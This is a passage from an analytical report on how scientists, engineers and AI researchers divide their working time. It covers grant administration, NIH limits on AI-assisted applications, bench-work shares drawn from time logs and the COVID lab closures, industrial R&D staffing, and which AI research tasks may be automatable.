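Larger grants bring more administration. PIs with less than $100,000 in federal awards spent 11 percent of their federal research time on post-award administration, and those with more than $3 million spent 25 percent. At that scale, a PI has staff to pay and partners to supervise.

The differences between fields are harder to interpret. Post-award administration took 11.6 percent of research time in the physical sciences and mathematics but 24 percent in education and the humanities. The higher percentage may not mean more hours of paperwork, because researchers in education and the humanities also tended to have less research time in their jobs. Five hours of administration is a quarter of a 20-hour research week and half of a 10-hour one.

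Both federal agencies and universities create this work. Animal researchers may answer to both the Department of Agriculture and the Public Health Service, whose requirements sometimes conflict, according to the National Academies. Universities then add rules of their own, which Rockwell attributes to audits and the fear of audits, since auditors from the same agency can read a regulation differently. For many animal studies, no regulation requires universities to renew approval every year, but some do so anyway, according to a 2018 survey of animal research by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities. Many of the web systems that Rockwell describes also moved work onto researchers by requiring the PI to log in personally and enter routine information that a secretary had once handled.

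In 2005, 97 percent of PIs said that administrative staff could effectively take over some of their grant management, although Rockwell specifies that these staff would have to be trained project managers who knew the field. In 2012, the typical PI expected such help to save 27 percent of requirements time, which would reduce it from 42 to about 31 percent of federal research time. About a quarter of PIs expected to save a tenth or less of their requirements time, and a fifth expected to save more than half.

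There is some old evidence on whether PIs would spend the saved hours on research. In the mid-1990s, after federal agencies had relaxed some grant rules, the FDP surveyed more than 2,500 faculty members. They reported spending 90 percent of the time they saved on scholarly activity, and 73 percent of that on conducting research, so about two-thirds of the saved time went to research. They had wanted the change, so they may have overstated its benefits. Some added that new administrative duties would probably take up much of the time they had gained.

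### Writing proposals

Proposals take more of a PI's federal research time than any other requirement. The astronomer Ted von Hippel and the psychologist Courtney von Hippel surveyed researchers in their two fields and found that an average proposal took the PI 116 hours and co-investigators 55 hours, a total of more than four 40-hour weeks.

Schneider and colleagues put the failure rate of these proposals at 80 to 90 percent. Applicants together spend 855 hours for every award if one proposal in five succeeds, and 1,710 hours if one in ten does.

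The 2.8 hours a week in the conversion above come to about 135 hours over a 48-week year, enough for the PI's part in a single proposal. But the professors in Myers's survey who expected to raise money planned to spend 7 hours a week on it, enough for almost three proposals. Some of this gap comes from applications to foundations and companies, which the FDP did not ask about. PIs answering the FDP surveys may also have thought mainly of projects that had won money and overlooked failed applications, in which case the surveys understate the time spent on proposals.

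In 2012, PIs made 935 comments about proposals. They complained about the time proposals took from research in 388 of them, too much effort for too little benefit in 347, and unnecessary requirements or detail in 334. Many PIs wanted agencies to ask for the administrative parts, such as detailed budgets, ethics approvals and data management plans, only after reviewers had approved the science. Suppose that 40 of a proposal's 171 hours go on these parts and one proposal in five succeeds. Postponing them would save the four unsuccessful teams 160 hours in total, reducing the time spent per award from 855 hours to 695. Most of the time would still be needed, because it would go on the scientific argument.

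It is disputed whether time spent on a proposal's scientific argument is wasted. Schneider and colleagues concede that parts of proposal writing may contribute to the research. To write a proposal, a PI has to choose a question, say why it matters, pick a method and anticipate objections, and a good scientist would do much of that without a funder. Writing also makes co-investigators settle disagreements before anyone buys equipment. Myers found that professors who planned more fundraising did not plan detectably less research, which fits this view but does not prove it.

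PIs who call proposals a waste of time cite their experiences with rejection. Some told the FDP that reviewers had not read their proposals carefully or lacked the expertise to judge them. Others had revised a proposal to satisfy one panel, only for the next panel to object to the changes. Time spent on such revisions can improve a proposal's chances of funding without improving the science, and sometimes it improves neither.

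The dispute over whether proposal writing counts as research is largely about what happens to rejected plans. A PI who sends the same idea to five funders does the hard thinking once and can use it if any of them funds the work. A PI who writes up five different ideas and gets money for one may never carry out the other four. Time surveys record only the hours, so they don't distinguish these cases. Counting all proposal writing as research raises active research from 58 to 73 percent of federal research time and lowers the remaining requirements to 27 percent, or about 10 percent of the working week.

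### New rules since 2018

The latest FDP survey on Masucci's March 2025 list is from 2018, and the government has introduced many new requirements since then. In January 2021, a presidential memorandum on research security set broad rules for disclosing foreign ties. It also required institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research funds to run programmes covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and export control training. Since 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has required a data management and sharing plan for every project it funds. Previously, only projects costing at least $500,000 a year needed one.

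The National Academies report that 62 percent of the research regulations and policies that federal agencies have adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. This count is a poor measure of hours, because it gives a small revision the same weight as a new set of rules. Although part of the surge came before 2018, the share of time spent on requirements rose by only two percentage points between the second and third FDP surveys. One explanation is that universities hired people to absorb the work. According to the National Academies, the FDP's surveys also show institutions using shrinking resources to hire more staff for this purpose.

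The 116 universities and other institutions that received more than $100 million in federal research funds in 2020 expected to spend an average of $444,008 a year on research security disclosures, and smaller institutions expected to spend $100,202. The estimates for complying with NIH's data-sharing policy were nearly $1.4 million a year for large institutions and just over $1 million for smaller ones. Small universities have far fewer grants to spread that cost over, so their professors are more likely to end up doing the work themselves.

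Attempts at reform have mostly stalled. In 2016 the National Academies recommended a research policy board to coordinate federal rules, and Congress legislated for one that year in the 21st Century Cures Act, but the government never created it (Leshner and Helman, 2025, *Simplify Research Regulations*). Agencies did adopt a 2016 proposal to let a single ethics board review a study that involves several institutions. According to the National Academies, new requirements have largely offset any efficiencies the reforms achieved.

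The 2025 report contains 53 options for reform in seven areas, from grant proposals to research on animals, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Its general advice is to harmonise rules across agencies, match oversight to the level of risk, and use technology to simplify compliance. The committee cites banks and other financial firms that use AI to help with compliance. The FDP has been working on smaller remedies, including model agreements for sharing data between universities and a shared system for the CVs and lists of current funding that agencies require.

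### Applications written with AI

Language models can draft proposal text, so they ought to reduce the 171 hours, but NIH's experience suggests that some researchers used them to submit more applications instead. In a Federal Register notice, NIH (2025) acknowledged that AI may ease the burden of preparing applications, but said that large numbers of rapid submissions from a single PI may strain its review process. It also reported evidence that AI tools had enabled PIs to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

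At 116 hours each, 40 applications would take a PI 4,640 hours, or nearly two years of 50-hour weeks. Anyone who submits that many in a year must be spending far less time on each, either because AI drafts them or because nobody checks the drafts closely. NIH says that relatively few PIs submit more than six applications a year, and one person with 40 is weak evidence of how much time AI saves a typical applicant.

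NIH responded with two rules. Starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline, NIH accepts at most six applications per PI in a calendar year, according to *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco. Renewals, resubmissions and revisions count towards the six, but training grants and conference grants do not. An application counts towards the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to consider it, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*.

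The other rule is that NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires PIs to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application before the university will process it. Because the rule applies to single sections, it is unclear how much a PI may safely rely on a language model to write the budget justification or data plan, the parts that PIs most resent writing.

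The effect of AI on total hours depends on how many more applications people write. With N applications, h hours for each and G awards, the hours spent per award are

H = Nh/G.

A funder with a fixed budget makes roughly the same number of awards however many people apply. Suppose 1,000 applications, each taking 171 hours, compete for 200 awards, and AI halves the hours per application.

| Applications | Hours each | Success rate | Hours per award |
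|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, without AI | 171 | 20% | 855 |
| 1,000, with AI | 85.5 | 20% | 428 |
| 2,000, with AI | 85.5 | 10% | 855 |
| 3,000, with AI | 85.5 | 7% | 1,283 |

If applications double, the time saving disappears. This can happen even when every PI acts sensibly, because each gains by submitting one more application, while the harm falls mostly on other applicants, whose chances decline. Because reviewers compare proposals, PIs could also use the saved hours to polish each application, and the hours spent on each one would then rise again.

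A limit on applications therefore makes it more likely that AI will save researchers time, because the number of applications can't grow indefinitely. However, NIH's limit of six a year is loose. Six applications at 116 hours each would take a PI 14 or 15 hours a week all year, about twice what professors who raise money plan to spend on it. A PI who now submits two a year could triple that without breaking the rule.

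Extra applications also take up reviewers' time. Reviewers are mostly scientists with projects of their own, and the FDP surveys count their reviewing as professional service rather than requirements time. If AI lets PIs write more proposals in fewer hours, the 42 percent figure for requirements time could fall even as scientists as a group spend more time on the grant system.

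## Who works at the bench and for how long

Surveys of professors' time are a poor guide to how much bench work science involves, because professors do little of it. In a typical biology group, the principal investigator chooses the questions, raises the money and edits the papers, while PhD students, postdocs and technicians grow the cells and run the instruments. Thinking and bench work are therefore divided among people as well as within each person's day.

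The largest body of evidence on who does what comes from contribution statements, short notes in which a paper's authors say who designed the study, ran the experiments, analysed the data and wrote the text. These statements do not give hours. The only sources for hours are time logs and surveys, which are much smaller.

### Who does what on a paper

PLOS, a non-profit publisher of scientific journals, requires a contribution statement for every paper. In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues collected the statements from 87,002 articles that PLOS published between 2008 and 2013. The articles have 632,799 authorships (one person's name on one paper). PLOS did not record job titles, so the researchers used years since an author's first publication to measure career stage.

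| Task | Share of authorships | Average years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed the data | 51% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49% | 6.8 |
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 46% | 13.2 |
| Wrote the paper | 45% | 12.6 |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 35% | 12.7 |

People who run experiments have about half as much experience as those who design them. In the first seven years or so after their first paper, authors are more likely to run experiments than to do any other task. After about fourteen years, running experiments is the task they are least likely to do. Data analysis declines much less with age, so senior scientists seem to stop running experiments long before they stop analyzing data.

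Authors who did only one task most often ran the experiments, while those who wrote the paper usually also designed the study and analysed the data. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, 27 to 29 percent of authors did a single task, and at most 10 percent did all five tasks. In mathematics and physics, about a quarter did all five. However, physicists tend to share credit widely, and Larivière and colleagues think that physicists' contribution statements reflect this custom more than an equal division of work. Mathematics and physics also each account for less than 1 percent of the articles.

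In biology, the first author usually did most of the experiments, and the last author is the head of the laboratory. *Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts* (2016) likewise reports that first authors run most of the experiments and last authors the fewest. Larivière and colleagues found that first authors took part in more than 82 percent of the tasks in every discipline, and last authors in 60 to 68 percent. In biomedical research, middle authors took part in only 42 percent. So the postdoc or student who does most of the bench work on a paper also does much of the thinking, and the people who do only bench work are mostly middle authors.

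In *The Division of Labor in Teams*, Haeussler and Sauermann (2016) examined 12,995 PLOS ONE papers with 83,727 authors. They classed authors who did at most 20 percent of the tasks listed on a paper as specialists and those who did more than 60 percent as generalists. About 21 percent of authors were specialists and almost 30 percent were generalists. Running experiments and supplying materials had the most specialists, and designing and writing had the most generalists.

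The division of labour also grows with team size. In teams of two, the average author did 80 percent of the listed tasks, compared with about 43 percent in teams of fourteen or more. Larger teams put more people on experiments and analysis, but the number who design the study or write the paper grows much more slowly. This suggests that bench work takes a larger share of hours in big laboratories than in small ones, though Haeussler and Sauermann did not measure hours.

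According to *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023), an earlier analysis of 85,260 PLOS articles found that women were more likely to perform experiments and men were more likely to design them and write the article. Seniority could explain part of the difference if the women in the sample were younger on average.

These statements can mislead as a measure of time. A student who spends 800 hours at the microscope and a postdoc who helps for one afternoon can both declare that they performed the experiments. Many technicians do not appear at all, because technical help alone does not qualify someone for authorship under the guidelines that medical journals follow. A PI who signs ten papers a year is counted ten times and a student who signs one is counted once, so the proportion of scientists who work at the bench is probably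 higher than the 49 percent figure for authorships. Authors also negotiate the statements among themselves, and Haeussler and Sauermann note that powerful members of a team may claim work they did not do.

The division of labour may have changed since language models became widely available. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied 117,211 PLOS ONE papers from 2018 to 2025, which use a newer form with fourteen roles, and combined the roles into six groups of tasks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fewer authors shared each task than the earlier trend implied, and each author took on a narrower range of tasks. The shift was concentrated in teams whose members had not all published together before.

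The change is hard to see in the raw averages. Authors took part in 3.22 of the six groups of tasks in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25. But teams shrank from 6.6 to 6.2 authors, and people in smaller teams usually do more of the tasks, so a flat average can hide narrower roles. Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of language models from other changes after 2022, because every team gained access at the same time. Their main results also group experiments with statistical analysis and making charts, which would hide a change in bench work alone.

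### Postdocs who timed themselves

Two biologists, Elisa Granato in Oxford and Christoph Ziegenhain in Stockholm, each logged their working time twice, about four years apart. *Days in the Life of a Postdoc* (Granato and Ziegenhain, 2022) describes the first log, which they started in late 2018, in their first year after the PhD. For several weeks, they used an app to record every task that lasted at least 30 seconds, including breaks. *Days in the Life of a Senior Postdoc* (Granato, van Moorsel and Ziegenhain, 2024) describes the second, which they kept in the fifth year after the PhD with a third biologist, Sofia van Moorsel in Zurich. This time the three logged 84 weeks in total.

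| | Hours per week | Lab work, share of week | Lab work, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granato, first year | 45.7 | 25% | 11.4 |
| Granato, fifth year | 40 | 18% | 7.2 |
| Ziegenhain, first year | 51 | 32% | 16.3 |
| Ziegenhain, fifth year | 53 | 27% | 14.3 |

Breaks took about 14 percent of the logged time in both periods. Leaving them out raises the lab shares to 29 and 37 percent in the first year and 21 and 31 percent in the fifth. So even at the start of their careers, two people whose jobs centred on lab work spent only about a third of their working time doing experiments.

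The two postdocs used the rest of their time differently. In the first year, Ziegenhain, whose single-cell methods produce a lot of data, spent 32 percent of his time on data analysis and 3 percent on writing. Granato, a microbial ecologist, spent 8 percent on analysis and 16 percent on writing, because she was finishing a paper.

By the fifth year, Ziegenhain and Granato both spent much more of their time on administration, reading and supervision, but only Ziegenhain moved strongly towards meetings, email and writing. His share of time in meetings quadrupled to about 14 percent and his share in supervision and teaching grew sixfold, while his share in data analysis fell. During this second log he became a junior group leader, while Granato became an independent research fellow, which changed her daily tasks much less. This suggests that taking charge of a group changes a scientist's week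 more than extra years of experience do, although the comparison covers only two people.

The longer log also showed that all three biologists alternated between periods of intense experiments, lasting from a few weeks to several months, and periods with little or no lab work. This makes short logs unreliable. For example, a postdoc who spent 40 percent of her time at the bench for three months and 5 percent for the next three would average 22.5 percent, but a six-week log could show either 40 or 5.

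A researcher's share of bench time also depends on the stage of the project. In Stitch Fix's *quantifying my transition from academia to data science* (2015), a former neuroscience postdoc describes timing her work for three years, first at the University of Pennsylvania and then at the clothing company Stitch Fix. She spent most of her two postdoc years collecting and processing data, and only about 20 percent on analysis. If she had stayed, analysis and writing would have replaced the experiments. If a postdoc like her spent 60 percent of the first two years at the bench and 10 percent of the next two, her average over the four years would be 35 percent, similar to what Granato and Ziegenhain logged.

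These logs come from four postdocs who chose to time themselves and publish the results. Granato and colleagues say their schedules do not represent postdocs as a whole. Van Moorsel, a plant ecologist with two small children, worked almost only on weekdays and had much longer uninterrupted sessions of lab work than the others, partly because her work includes days in the field. But the logs have an advantage over the large surveys of professors because they did not rely on anyone's memory of how a week went.

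### How project time divides

Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* reports a survey in which a neuroscientist asked colleagues in two departments how the time on a research project divides among design, piloting, data collection, analysis, writing and review. Among about 95 replies, the median share was 26 percent for data analysis and 24 percent for data collection.

The blog post concludes that analysis is the most time-consuming part of research, but a gap of two percentage points is too small to support this, because respondents answered from memory and their replies varied widely. The post also suggests that brain-imaging studies need less time to collect data and more to analyse it than molecular neuroscience does, but the survey had no question about subfields.

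People who gave data collection a larger share tended to give analysis a smaller one, with a correlation of −0.23. This means little because the six shares had to add up to 100 percent, which alone would give any two shares a correlation of −1/(6 − 1), or −0.2, if all six varied randomly and equally. Design had a stronger negative correlation, −0.38, with both collection and analysis. The post suggests that careful design may save time later. Another possibility is that experiments in some subfields are hard to design but quick to run.

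The 24 percent for data collection is a share of project time, which excludes teaching, committees and most administration. A neuroscientist who spends 70 percent of the week on projects would therefore spend about 17 percent of the week collecting data. Some of that may not be bench work, because data collection can also mean watching a scanner, downloading recordings or supervising an assistant.

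In *A Week in a Scientist's Life*, Grimwade describes an older survey by the magazine *The Scientist*, which received 347 replies from readers. They worked an average of 52 hours a week and spent more than half of their time on experiments, writing and reading. Compared with five years earlier, 37 percent spent more time planning experiments and 55 percent spent less time doing them.

Grimwade wonders whether graduate students were making up the difference, which would fit the pattern in the PLOS statements. Everyone surveyed had aged five years since the start of the comparison, and scientists tend to leave the bench as they get older. Respondents could have given the same answers even if the scientific workforce's total bench hours had never changed, because new students had replaced the readers who moved to office work.

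### Thinking at the bench

Time logs leave out the decisions a scientist makes at the bench, such as whether a strange result is a discovery or a contaminated sample. Granato and Ziegenhain logged thinking and planning separately, and Granato's share was about three times Ziegenhain's. But Ziegenhain spent a third of his time analysing data, which also involves a lot of thinking, so the difference may mostly reflect how each of them labelled their work.

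The contribution statements offer indirect evidence that the same people tend to do the bench work and the reasoning. Haeussler and Sauermann compared authors on the same paper and found that those who ran the experiments were also more likely to analyse the data. Drawing on qualitative studies of laboratories, such as one by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar (1979), they suggest that each task may depend on the other. If the results of Monday's experiment determine what to do on Tuesday, it is inefficient for one person to run the experiments and another to interpret them.

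Some work that scientists count as experiment is done at a computer. The neuroscientist who joined Stitch Fix spent up to three hours after each day's experiment extracting the timing of nerve signals from voltage recordings. If she recorded for eight hours and then spent three on extraction, 27 percent of her day would be computer work. She describes her time on experiments as both collecting and processing data, so her share of bench work was lower than it appears in her log.

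The sources of new ideas are harder to trace. In the PLOS statements, senior scientists get credit for most of the design, but a PI may design a study around something odd that a student noticed in a dish. The student would get credit for performing the experiments and perhaps nothing else. Neither time logs nor contribution statements can show how often this happens.

### When the laboratories closed

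In the spring of 2020, the pandemic led most universities to close their buildings to non-essential staff. Mathematicians could carry on at home but biochemists could not, so comparing the two groups in this natural experiment gives some idea of how much research depends on physical access.

On 13 April 2020, Myers, Tham and colleagues emailed scientists in the United States and Europe to ask about their working hours before the pandemic and at the time of the survey. Within a week, 4,535 professors and other PIs had replied in full. Their average week had fallen from 61 hours to 54 (*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*). An earlier version of the article, *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020), breaks down the change by activity.

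| Activity | Change in hours |
|---|---|
| Research | −24% |
| Fundraising | −9% |
| Teaching | −2% |
| Everything else | −1% |
| Whole week | −11% |

Research time fell by 30 to 40 percent in biochemistry, biology, chemistry and chemical engineering. It fell least in fields such as mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics, where the drop was as little as a quarter of that in the most affected fields. The gap between laboratory fields and the others remained after controlling for personal circumstances such as age and children.

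Scientists with a child aged five or younger lost 17 percent more research time than otherwise similar colleagues, the largest effect the researchers found for any personal characteristic. Women lost 5 percent more than men in similar circumstances. However, 21 percent of respondents spent more time on research than before.

Differences between fields explain little of the variation between individuals. The standard deviation of the field averages was 7.4 percentage points, while individuals varied around their field's average with a standard deviation of 50.5. As a rough calculation, fields account for

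7.4² / (7.4² + 50.5²) = 0.02,

or 2 percent of the total variance. So knowing that someone was a biochemist said very little about how that person's research time had changed, although biochemists as a group lost far more than mathematicians.

The fall in laboratory fields is also a mixture of two effects, because everybody had to deal with closed schools, online teaching and worry. Let L be the total loss of research time in a laboratory field and d the loss from this general disruption. If closing the laboratory removed a share b of the remaining research time, then

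1 − L = (1 − d)(1 − b), so b = 1 − (1 − L)/(1 − d).

Based on the least affected fields, d is about 10 percent, and with L between 30 and 40 percent, b is between 22 and 33 percent. Professors in the later American survey spent 37 percent of their week on research, so the part that needed an open laboratory would be 8 to 12 percent of the week.

This estimate covers only PIs and doesn't directly measure their bench work, because it also includes time spent supervising students at the bench and discussing new data, both of which stopped when the students went home. PIs' true dependence on the laboratory could be larger, since some wrote up old results instead and others had permission to keep their laboratories open. The survey also took place only about a month into the closures, and PIs would have had less left to analyse as months passed without new data.

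The sample is also weak. Only 1.6 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and Myers and colleagues think that people with large changes to report were more likely to do so. Women and parents seem to have been overrepresented compared with a national survey of people with doctorates. Respondents reported their hours before the pandemic from memory, and their average of 61 hours is 12 more than professors expected to work in the later American survey. These problems affect the size of the fall more than the ranking of the fields, unless biochemists with large falls to report were more likely to reply than mathematicians with large falls.

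### Estimating the bench share

Combining this evidence gives rough ranges for how much of the working week people in a biology or chemistry group spend at the bench. The ranges for PhD students and technicians are guesses, because the logs above cover only postdocs.

| Role | Bench share of working week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 0–10% | Contribution statements and the 2020 closures |
| Postdoc | 20–40% | Time logs of a few biologists |
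| PhD student | 25–60% | Guess, from the logs and the career pattern in contribution statements |
| Technician | 50–90% | Guess, from the nature of the job |

The range for postdocs is an average over a whole project, and their share of time at the bench can be well above 50 percent during intense data collection. PhD students have fewer meetings and less administration than postdocs, which raises their share, but courses and thesis writing lower it.

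Suppose a group has a PI who works 50 hours a week, two postdocs and three PhD students who work 45 hours each, and a technician who works 40, for a total of 315 hours. The group's bench time is between 72 hours (23 percent), using the low end of each range, and 158 hours (50 percent), using the high end. A survey of the PI alone would give a figure of 10 percent or less. Most of the uncertainty comes from the three students, whose combined bench time ranges from 34 to 81 hours a week.

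The group's bench share depends on its mix of people. If the group replaces one of the students with a second technician, the range becomes 26 to 54 percent. If it replaces two students with postdocs who only analyse data, the range falls to 16 to 33 percent. A single bench share for "biology" is therefore less informative than the share for each role and the number of people in that role.

The evidence for other fields is thinner. In mathematics, theoretical physics, economics and most of computer science, the share of time spent at the bench is close to zero for everyone, since these researchers rarely handle samples or instruments. Neuroscientists spent 24 percent of project time on data collection, which suggests a group average near the lower end of the biology range, but the respondents' roles are unknown. The large loss of research time in chemistry in 2020 shows that PIs in that field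 depend on their laboratories about as much as biologists do, so a similar range is plausible but unconfirmed.

Ecology and geology are harder to classify because fieldwork is seasonal. A geologist who spends eight weeks a year in the field and does no other physical work has a bench share of about 17 percent over a 48-week year, and one who also prepares samples all winter could have three times that share. In clinical medicine, much of the work that must be done in person is with patients, and a nurse may do it as part of ordinary care, so the hours may not be recorded as research time.

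There also appear to be no good measurements of how much time company scientists spend at the bench. A company chemist has no lectures to give or grants to write, so she could spend far more of the week at the bench than a university postdoc. She could also spend far less if her employer gives routine experiments to technicians or pays another firm to run them.

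## How engineers, programmers and AI researchers spend their time

Companies do most American R&D, so surveys of professors and postdocs cover only a small part of it. US spending on R&D was an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026). Work done by businesses accounted for 77 percent of that spending, and work done by universities for about 11 percent.

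Every year, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, surveys companies with at least ten employees. Its *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives the make-up of their R&D staff in 2023.

| Group | People | Share of R&D staff |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, meaning scientists, engineers and their managers | 1.4 million | 68% |
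| Technicians and equivalent staff | 502,000 | 24% |
| Clerical and other support staff | 187,000 | 9% |

Only 148,000 of these 2.1 million people, or 7 percent, have a PhD, so industry looks much smaller in statistics on scientists with doctorates, 37 percent of whom worked at for-profit businesses in 2021. Companies employed about 78 percent of all researchers in 2022. They had the equivalent of 1.316 million full-time researchers (NCSES's *Domestic employment, R&D employment by sex and work activity*), out of an OECD national total of 1.68 million (*R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table from the German research ministry, BMFTR). The percentage is approximate because the two sources may not count people in the same way.

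Businesses employed 72 percent of R&D staff, including technicians, in the United States in 2022. This was within the range of 59 to 75 percent in the nine other countries for which BMFTR gives 2023 figures.

Company research also has a different purpose from most university research. Of the $722 billion that American companies spent on R&D in 2023, 79 percent went to development, the use of existing knowledge to make new products and processes or improve old ones. Basic research, which has no immediate commercial use in view, took 6 percent. Development is hard to separate from other work, since the same engineer may design a new pump in the morning and fix a customer's old one in the afternoon. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* reports that some companies removed spending from their 2023 returns because it did not meet the definition of R&D. These corrections lowered the national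 total enough that NCSES warns against comparing it directly with earlier years.

There is much less evidence on how industrial researchers spend their hours than on how much money they spend. Companies, unlike universities, have no need to divide salaries between teaching and research. A company that does time its engineers probably wants to raise their productivity and has little to gain from publishing the results. Some studies are published, however. *Improving engineering productivity* (Evers, Oehler and Tucker, 1998) describes a time study that engineers at the defence company Raytheon carried out in 1996 to identify what affects the working day of engineers on product development projects. Most engineers did not yet have the internet at their desks, and their days have probably changed a great deal since.

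### Design engineers

The psychologist Mark Robinson's *The Development and Piloting of a Novel Methodology* (2005) reviews earlier research on how designers spend their time and describes a method he tested at the engine maker Rolls-Royce. He considered two observation studies from the 1990s by far the most intensive in the field.

Hales (1993) studied 27 designers working on a test rig for a gasifier, a plant that turns solid fuel into gas. They spent 47 percent of their time on the steps of the design process and the other 53 percent on planning, reviewing and reporting, cost estimating, looking for information, social contact and helping colleagues. When Hales reclassified the same hours using a longer list of activities, recognised design techniques took up only 22 percent, and reviewing and reporting took as much time.

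A designer spends about 19 hours of a 40-hour week on design under the first classification and about 9 under the second. Robinson thinks even the second may understate non-technical work, because Hales left out management roles and counted only hours directly attributable to the design project.

Designers' cognitive work also includes looking up a material's properties, reviewing a colleague's drawing and drafting a report, so neither figure measures all of it. Only the planning and cost estimating look like administration, and even those may require engineering judgement. Designers who spend 47 percent of their time on design could therefore easily spend 70 or 80 percent on cognitive work.

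The other study, by Marsh (1997), covered only how 13 designers exchanged information, which took a third of their working time.

| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Obtaining or receiving information | 12% |
| Attending meetings | 9% |
| Providing information to others | 8% |
| Overheads of passing information on | 4% |
| All information activities | 33% |

Outside meetings, the designers spent 11 percent of their time on information about processes and 6 percent on information about the product. Marsh suggested that the remaining 67 percent was available for design. Robinson objects that Marsh did not test this and that other tasks probably took up some of that time. The two studies are compatible if about 20 of those 67 percentage points went to planning, helping colleagues and similar duties, but the samples are too small and too different to say more.

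Hales and Marsh both relied on observers, but Robinson used random-moment sampling, with a hand-held computer that sounded an alarm or vibrated at a random point in each hour. He gave each moment several labels, because "working on the computer", "emailing", "talking to my manager" and "providing technical information" can all be true at once. With separate labels for what, how, why and with whom, an hour of email about a cracked turbine blade can count as both communication and engineering.

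Robinson produced the labels by sorting activities from previous studies, 27 interviews and company documents into groups. He then shadowed two designers for a day each and had senior engineers check the list.

Rolls-Royce wanted reliable estimates for activities that take as little as 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, or 3.125 percent. Robinson aimed for a margin of error of a tenth of the estimate in either direction, with 95 percent confidence. For a true share p, the number of signals this requires is

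n = 1.96²(1 − p)/(0.1²p),

which comes to 11,909 for p = 0.03125. An activity that takes 30 percent of the day needs only about 900 signals, so the small tasks account for nearly all the cost of such a study. Rolls-Royce offered 100 designers for the planned main study and allowed one signal an hour. Three weeks of eight signals a day would produce 12,000 answers, just enough.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but each designer gave 120 of them, and some designers always photocopy more than others. If stable differences between people account for 5 percent of the variation, the 12,000 answers carry as much information about designers in general as 12,000/(1 + 119 × 0.05), or about 1,700, independent ones. The estimate for a 15-minute activity would then range from 11 to 19 minutes instead of 13.5 to 16.5. Estimates for large activities would still be accurate enough for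 most purposes, with a margin of about two percentage points either way for one that takes 30 percent of the day.

Robinson also had the designers rate each activity as they did it, including how much it felt like "real engineering". The phrase comes from an earlier study of a high-technology company, whose designers contrasted real engineering with "the rest of the job" but disagreed about which activities counted as real engineering. If engineers in one company disagree about this, a questionnaire asking what share of their time is technical will partly measure their opinions about engineering.

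### Prototypes and tests

Building and testing products is the engineer's equivalent of bench work. The results that Robinson reports from Hales and Marsh do not show how long designers spent with physical parts. Even complete figures for designers would probably miss most of the building and testing, because machinists, mechanics and test technicians do much of it, just as students and technicians do most of the experiments in a biology laboratory.

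Technicians make up 24 percent of company R&D staff. If they spend between 50 and 90 percent of their time on hands-on work, the range guessed for laboratory technicians, this work would take 12 to 21 percent of all company R&D hours. This rough estimate would be higher if it included the time engineers themselves spend in workshops and on test sites, and lower if it accounted for the technicians who support software or computer systems and do almost no physical work.

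An average of this kind covers very different companies. Chemists and biologists at a drug company may need laboratories every day, while aircraft engine designers may work on screen for months before anyone cuts metal. A test can then occupy a large crew for a few weeks. A survey taken in a single month would therefore give a misleading figure for an engineering project, just as a six-week log does for a postdoc.

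### Software

Software, including software embedded in other goods, accounted for 42 percent of American business R&D spending in 2023, according to the National Science Board. That is about $300 billion, nearly three times what universities spent on all R&D. Manufacturers account for 55 percent of business R&D, and they do much of this software work, writing code for cars, medical devices and machine tools. A company's industry is therefore a poor guide to whether its researchers work with their hands.

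Programming needs almost no bench work. The exceptions are mainly in embedded software, where someone has to check, for example, that the brakes work on a real car. If a carmaker's software team has eight programmers who never leave their desks and two test engineers who spend 60 percent of their time in vehicles, hands-on work takes 12 percent of the team's hours.

The 42 percent is a share of spending, not of hours spent writing code. It includes the salaries of managers, designers and testers, as well as computing costs. Programmers also spend time working out what a customer wants, reading other people's code, reviewing changes, attending meetings and dealing with failures. Nearly all of these tasks are cognitive work, but some would be easier for a company to hand to an AI system than others. The amount of code AI writes therefore does not measure how much of a programmer's week it saves.

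### What AI researchers do

AI research is mostly a kind of software development in which the program learns from data. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their work. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI laboratories, two on open-source projects and one at a start-up, and two were graduate students. Four had experience developing large language models. Each interview lasted an hour, and the UK's AI Safety Institute funded the study.

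The participants described a cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Owen divided this cycle into eight tasks and summarised how hard the participants thought each would be to automate.

| Task | What it involves | Prospects for automation, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing research directions, thinking up improvements | Harder |
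| Detailed planning | Adapting ideas, planning experiments, setting priorities | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version of an experiment | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making an existing system faster or able to run at large scale | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing errors, finding causes, fixing code | Easier |
| Organising distributed training | Allocating computers, submitting jobs, investigating hardware faults | Unclear |
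| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, noticing and resolving problems | Easier |
| Analysing results | Interpreting outcomes, working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder |

Most participants also mentioned communicating with colleagues, usually informally, and studying other people's work.

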